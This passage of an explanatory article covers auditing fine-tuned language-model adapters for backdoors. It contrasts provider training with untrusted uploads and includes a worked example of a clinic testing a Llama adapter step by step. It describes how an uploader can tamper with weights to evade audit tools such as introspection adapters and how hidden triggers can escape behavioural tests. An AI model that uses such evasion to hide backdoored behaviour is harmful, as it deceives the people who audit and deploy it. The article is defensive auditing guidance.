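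The agent uses only black-box tools, although a provider has full access to the weights of both the base and fine-tuned models. Egler and colleagues expect that comparing the models' internals would improve detection. Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapter could give the agent a first suspicion to test, and so could the difference between the two models' weights. The provider can trust that this difference reflects only the training, because the customer never handles the file.

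### Uploads

An uploader controls the data, the training and the finished file, and can run any public audit tool on the file before anyone else sees it. The uploader can also alter the file, without changing the model's behaviour, so that tools calibrated on the base model, including introspection adapters, no longer report anything.

The researchers who demonstrated this attack on introspection adapters were thinking of a firm that gets a fine-tuned model from an untrustworthy supplier. When they asked Shenoy about it, they learned that the introspection adapter team had been thinking of a provider that trains its customers' models itself. Those customers can't alter the weights, so the attack doesn't apply. Neither side was wrong about the tool, but a reader who saw only that it "detects malicious fine-tunes" could easily have used it where it gives no protection.

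The critics conclude that anyone proposing an audit tool should state who could change what, and when, and whether the attacker knows about the tool. Egler and colleagues state most of this. Their attacker chooses the training data, and the audit takes place after training and before the customer can use the model. Many tools that read weights or activations lack such a statement, so an auditor of uploads should treat their published success rates as upper limits.

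An uploader can tamper with less in an adapter than in a merged model, because the auditor supplies the base. A buyer who is offered both should therefore ask for the adapter.

Any alarm from a comparison is still worth following up, because tampering that hides a behaviour from one tool may not hide it from another. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence than it would be for an internal fine-tune. Behavioural tests are harder to evade by editing the file, since an edit that preserves the model's behaviour also preserves the test results. However, the auditor must still find an input that triggers the behaviour.

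If nobody can identify the base of a full checkpoint, auditors can use only behavioural tests and scanners that need no reference model. A hub should use the fast screens only to decide which uploads to examine first.

### A worked example: a clinic and an adapter

Suppose a clinic wants a model to draft replies to patients' messages. A small software company offers an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the clinic plans to run it at full precision with no other adapters. The clinic doesn't have the training data. It should assume that the supplier controlled the data, the training and the file, and knew about the public audit tools. The cheapest tests come first, since they may settle the matter:

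1. **Check the files.** The clinic scans the download for code, accepts only safetensors weights, and records the file's hash. Unexplained code is a reason to stop. A clean scan has no bearing on how the model behaves.
2. **Check the base.** The clinic gets an attested copy of the base and compares the adapter's settings with it. A mismatch is more likely to be carelessness than an attack, so the clinic should ask the supplier for a corrected file and start again.
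3. **Test the job itself.** Staff take 300 old messages, remove the patients' details, and compare the replies with the adapter on and off. They also record any tool calls. If the replies are poor, the clinic can reject the adapter without looking for a backdoor. Good replies show only that the adapter is useful on messages like these.
4. **Compare with the base.** The clinic decomposes the weight difference and translates it into words, then runs Diff Mining on both web text and patients' messages. It needs both kinds of comparison because neither catches every backdoor. Medical words are to be expected. To find out which other words are normal, it can train a few clean adapters for the same job and look for words that appear only in the supplier's lists.
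5. **Follow up each lead.** Suppose a brand of painkiller ranks high on the lists. The clinic writes 100 messages about pain and runs them with the adapter on and off, varying details such as the patient's age and the date.
6. **Search without a lead.** Finally, the clinic tries a trigger scanner and, if one exists for this base, an introspection adapter. Anything they report becomes another lead for step 5. If they report nothing, that counts for little, because the supplier could have run them too.

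If the model in step 5 recommends the painkiller in 40 of the 100 replies with the adapter on and in none with it off, the adapter is causing the recommendations. The clinic still wouldn't know whether anyone intended this, since the training data could have come from a hospital that prescribes that brand. But it can reject the adapter or ask for a new one without knowing.

If the brand never comes up, the word could be noise, or the behaviour could depend on something the clinic didn't vary. The clinic can ask the supplier why the word is there, but a dishonest supplier can make up a reason.

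Suppose no test finds anything wrong, and none of the 300 replies in step 3 recommends a product by name. When something happens in none of $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about $3/n$, so the clinic can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of replies to similar messages do this. The model could still have a backdoor, because if one message in 1,000 contains the trigger, the chance that none of the 300 messages contains it is $0.999^{300}$, or 74%.

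The report on the adapter shouldn't call it safe or free of backdoors. It could read like this:

> The clinic tested the adapter file with the hash given below on the publisher's signed copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, at full precision and with no other adapters. The supplier chose the training data and produced the file, and could have tested it against public audit tools. The clinic did not see the training data. The clinic compared the adapted model with its base and found three leads. Follow-up tests explained two of them and left one open. None of 300 replies to past messages recommended a product by name, which suggests a rate below 1% for similar messages. These tests could miss a behaviour that depends on an input the clinic did not try, or one that the supplier designed to evade them. The result does not apply to any other version of the file or the base, to a compressed copy, or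 to use with other adapters.

The wording follows METR's practice of telling readers which evidence they can't see. It also includes the open lead, which a supplier might prefer to leave out. If the clinic later hears of a new kind of trigger, it can use the hash and the list of tests to work out what it still has to check.
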